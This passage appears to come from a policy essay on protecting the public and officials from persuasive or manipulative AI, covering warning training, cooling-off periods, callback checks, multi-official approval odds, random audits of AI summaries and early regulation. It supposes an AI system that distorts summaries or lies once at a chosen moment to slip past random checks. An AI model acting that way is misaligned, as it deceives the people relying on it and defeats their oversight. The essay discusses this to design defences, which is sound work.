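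Wachowiak and colleagues tried something similar by telling simulated people to watch for urgency, guilt, flattery and claims of authority, and to ask for evidence. This worked fairly well, though several wardens, which warned the simulated people about manipulation, did better. The manipulator's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its warning than when it could only signal a risk. If real people react the same way, telling them to "be careful with AI" will achieve little.

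Even good training has a serious limit. People can learn to notice guilt and false urgency, but Gemini did about as well on public policy when it used far fewer of these tactics. Trained listeners may find nothing obvious to object to in a rapid stream of factual claims, which contains far too many to check. Teaching people to distrust such claims anyway would also make them reject good advice.

A waiting period can help even if no one spots the manipulation, because a chatbot's effect on people's opinions often fades within weeks or months. EU law already gives shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. A similar delay before someone transfers her savings on a chatbot's advice would give the effect time to weaken and her family time to ask questions. The delay would help less if she kept discussing the decision with the same chatbot.

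### Protecting the people worth persuading

Officials and executives can rely on procedures as well as their own judgement. Careful firms already protect themselves against impersonators by calling back on a number they know before they send money. This works even when the fake voice is perfect, because the check goes through a second channel. A minister could similarly have someone check an important claim against the original documents, without using the AI system that made it. The British police who banned Israeli fans because of a football match that never took place could have found the error by asking the club.

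Requiring several people to agree also helps, but it has a price. Suppose a misleading case would convince any one official 30% of the time, and a sound case 90% of the time. If three officials judge independently, the results are:

| Who must agree | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 30% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 22% | 97% |
| All three | 3% | 73% |

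Requiring unanimity makes sense for decisions that nobody can undo, such as giving an AI system control of weapons or of its own monitoring, but it would block too many good proposals on routine matters.

The figures depend on the officials judging independently. If all three read a briefing by the same AI system, one well-chosen lie could fool them all, and the 3% could rise towards 30%. At least one official should therefore get separate advice, preferably from people who have read the sources themselves. A different company's AI would help less if it had learned the same mistakes from the same training text.

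A government could also compare a random sample of AI summaries with the originals. If staff check 10% of them and the system distorts 20, the chance of checking at least one distorted summary is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But a system that waited for the right moment and lied only once would have a 90% chance of escaping the check. So random checks are a good defence against a long campaign, but any decision with very high stakes needs its own check. Staff at AI companies decide how much freedom the systems get, so they need these protections as much as ministers do.

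All this takes time, and people under pressure skip procedures that slow them down. People also find it hard to keep checking a system that has been right for two years.

### Acting before there is proof

The Centre for Future Generations argues that governments should not wait for proof of harm across the whole population, because harm may fall on a few people in particular circumstances and be hidden in the average. If a chatbot made 1% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would change by only 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. AI companies hold the detailed records that could reveal such cases, so the Centre wants the law to give independent researchers access to them from the start.

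Laws are also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the makers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. China moved faster, putting its rules on AI companions into effect three months after publishing the final version. But a government that started writing rules only after a model had shown superhuman persuasion might have less than three months.

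People who would rather wait can argue that early rules easily miss their target. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the obvious law would have restricted personal profiles, but that would have done little about chatbots, which seem to persuade strangers mainly with facts. Early rules can also take away things people value. A strict ban on emotional dependence might close a service that comforts a housebound widower, and he would feel that loss immediately, even if the danger never arrived.

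A rule is worth having early if

chance of the harm × size of the harm × share the rule would prevent > cost of the rule

Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion in lost services and prevent 40% of a $100 billion harm. The rule's expected benefit is $2 billion if the harm has a 5% chance of arriving before a later law could take effect, but only $0.4 billion if the chance is 1%. The rule is therefore worth adopting only at the higher chance, and nobody can currently tell whether the chance is 5% or 1%.

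That uncertainty matters much less for measures that are easy to adopt. Calling someone back on a known number, checking a sample of AI summaries and giving researchers access to data would help against today's scams and errors even if no model ever became superhumanly persuasive. Bans on entire types of service are harder to justify in advance. Lawmakers who want them anyway could give them an expiry date, so that the evidence has to be reviewed again before they are renewed.
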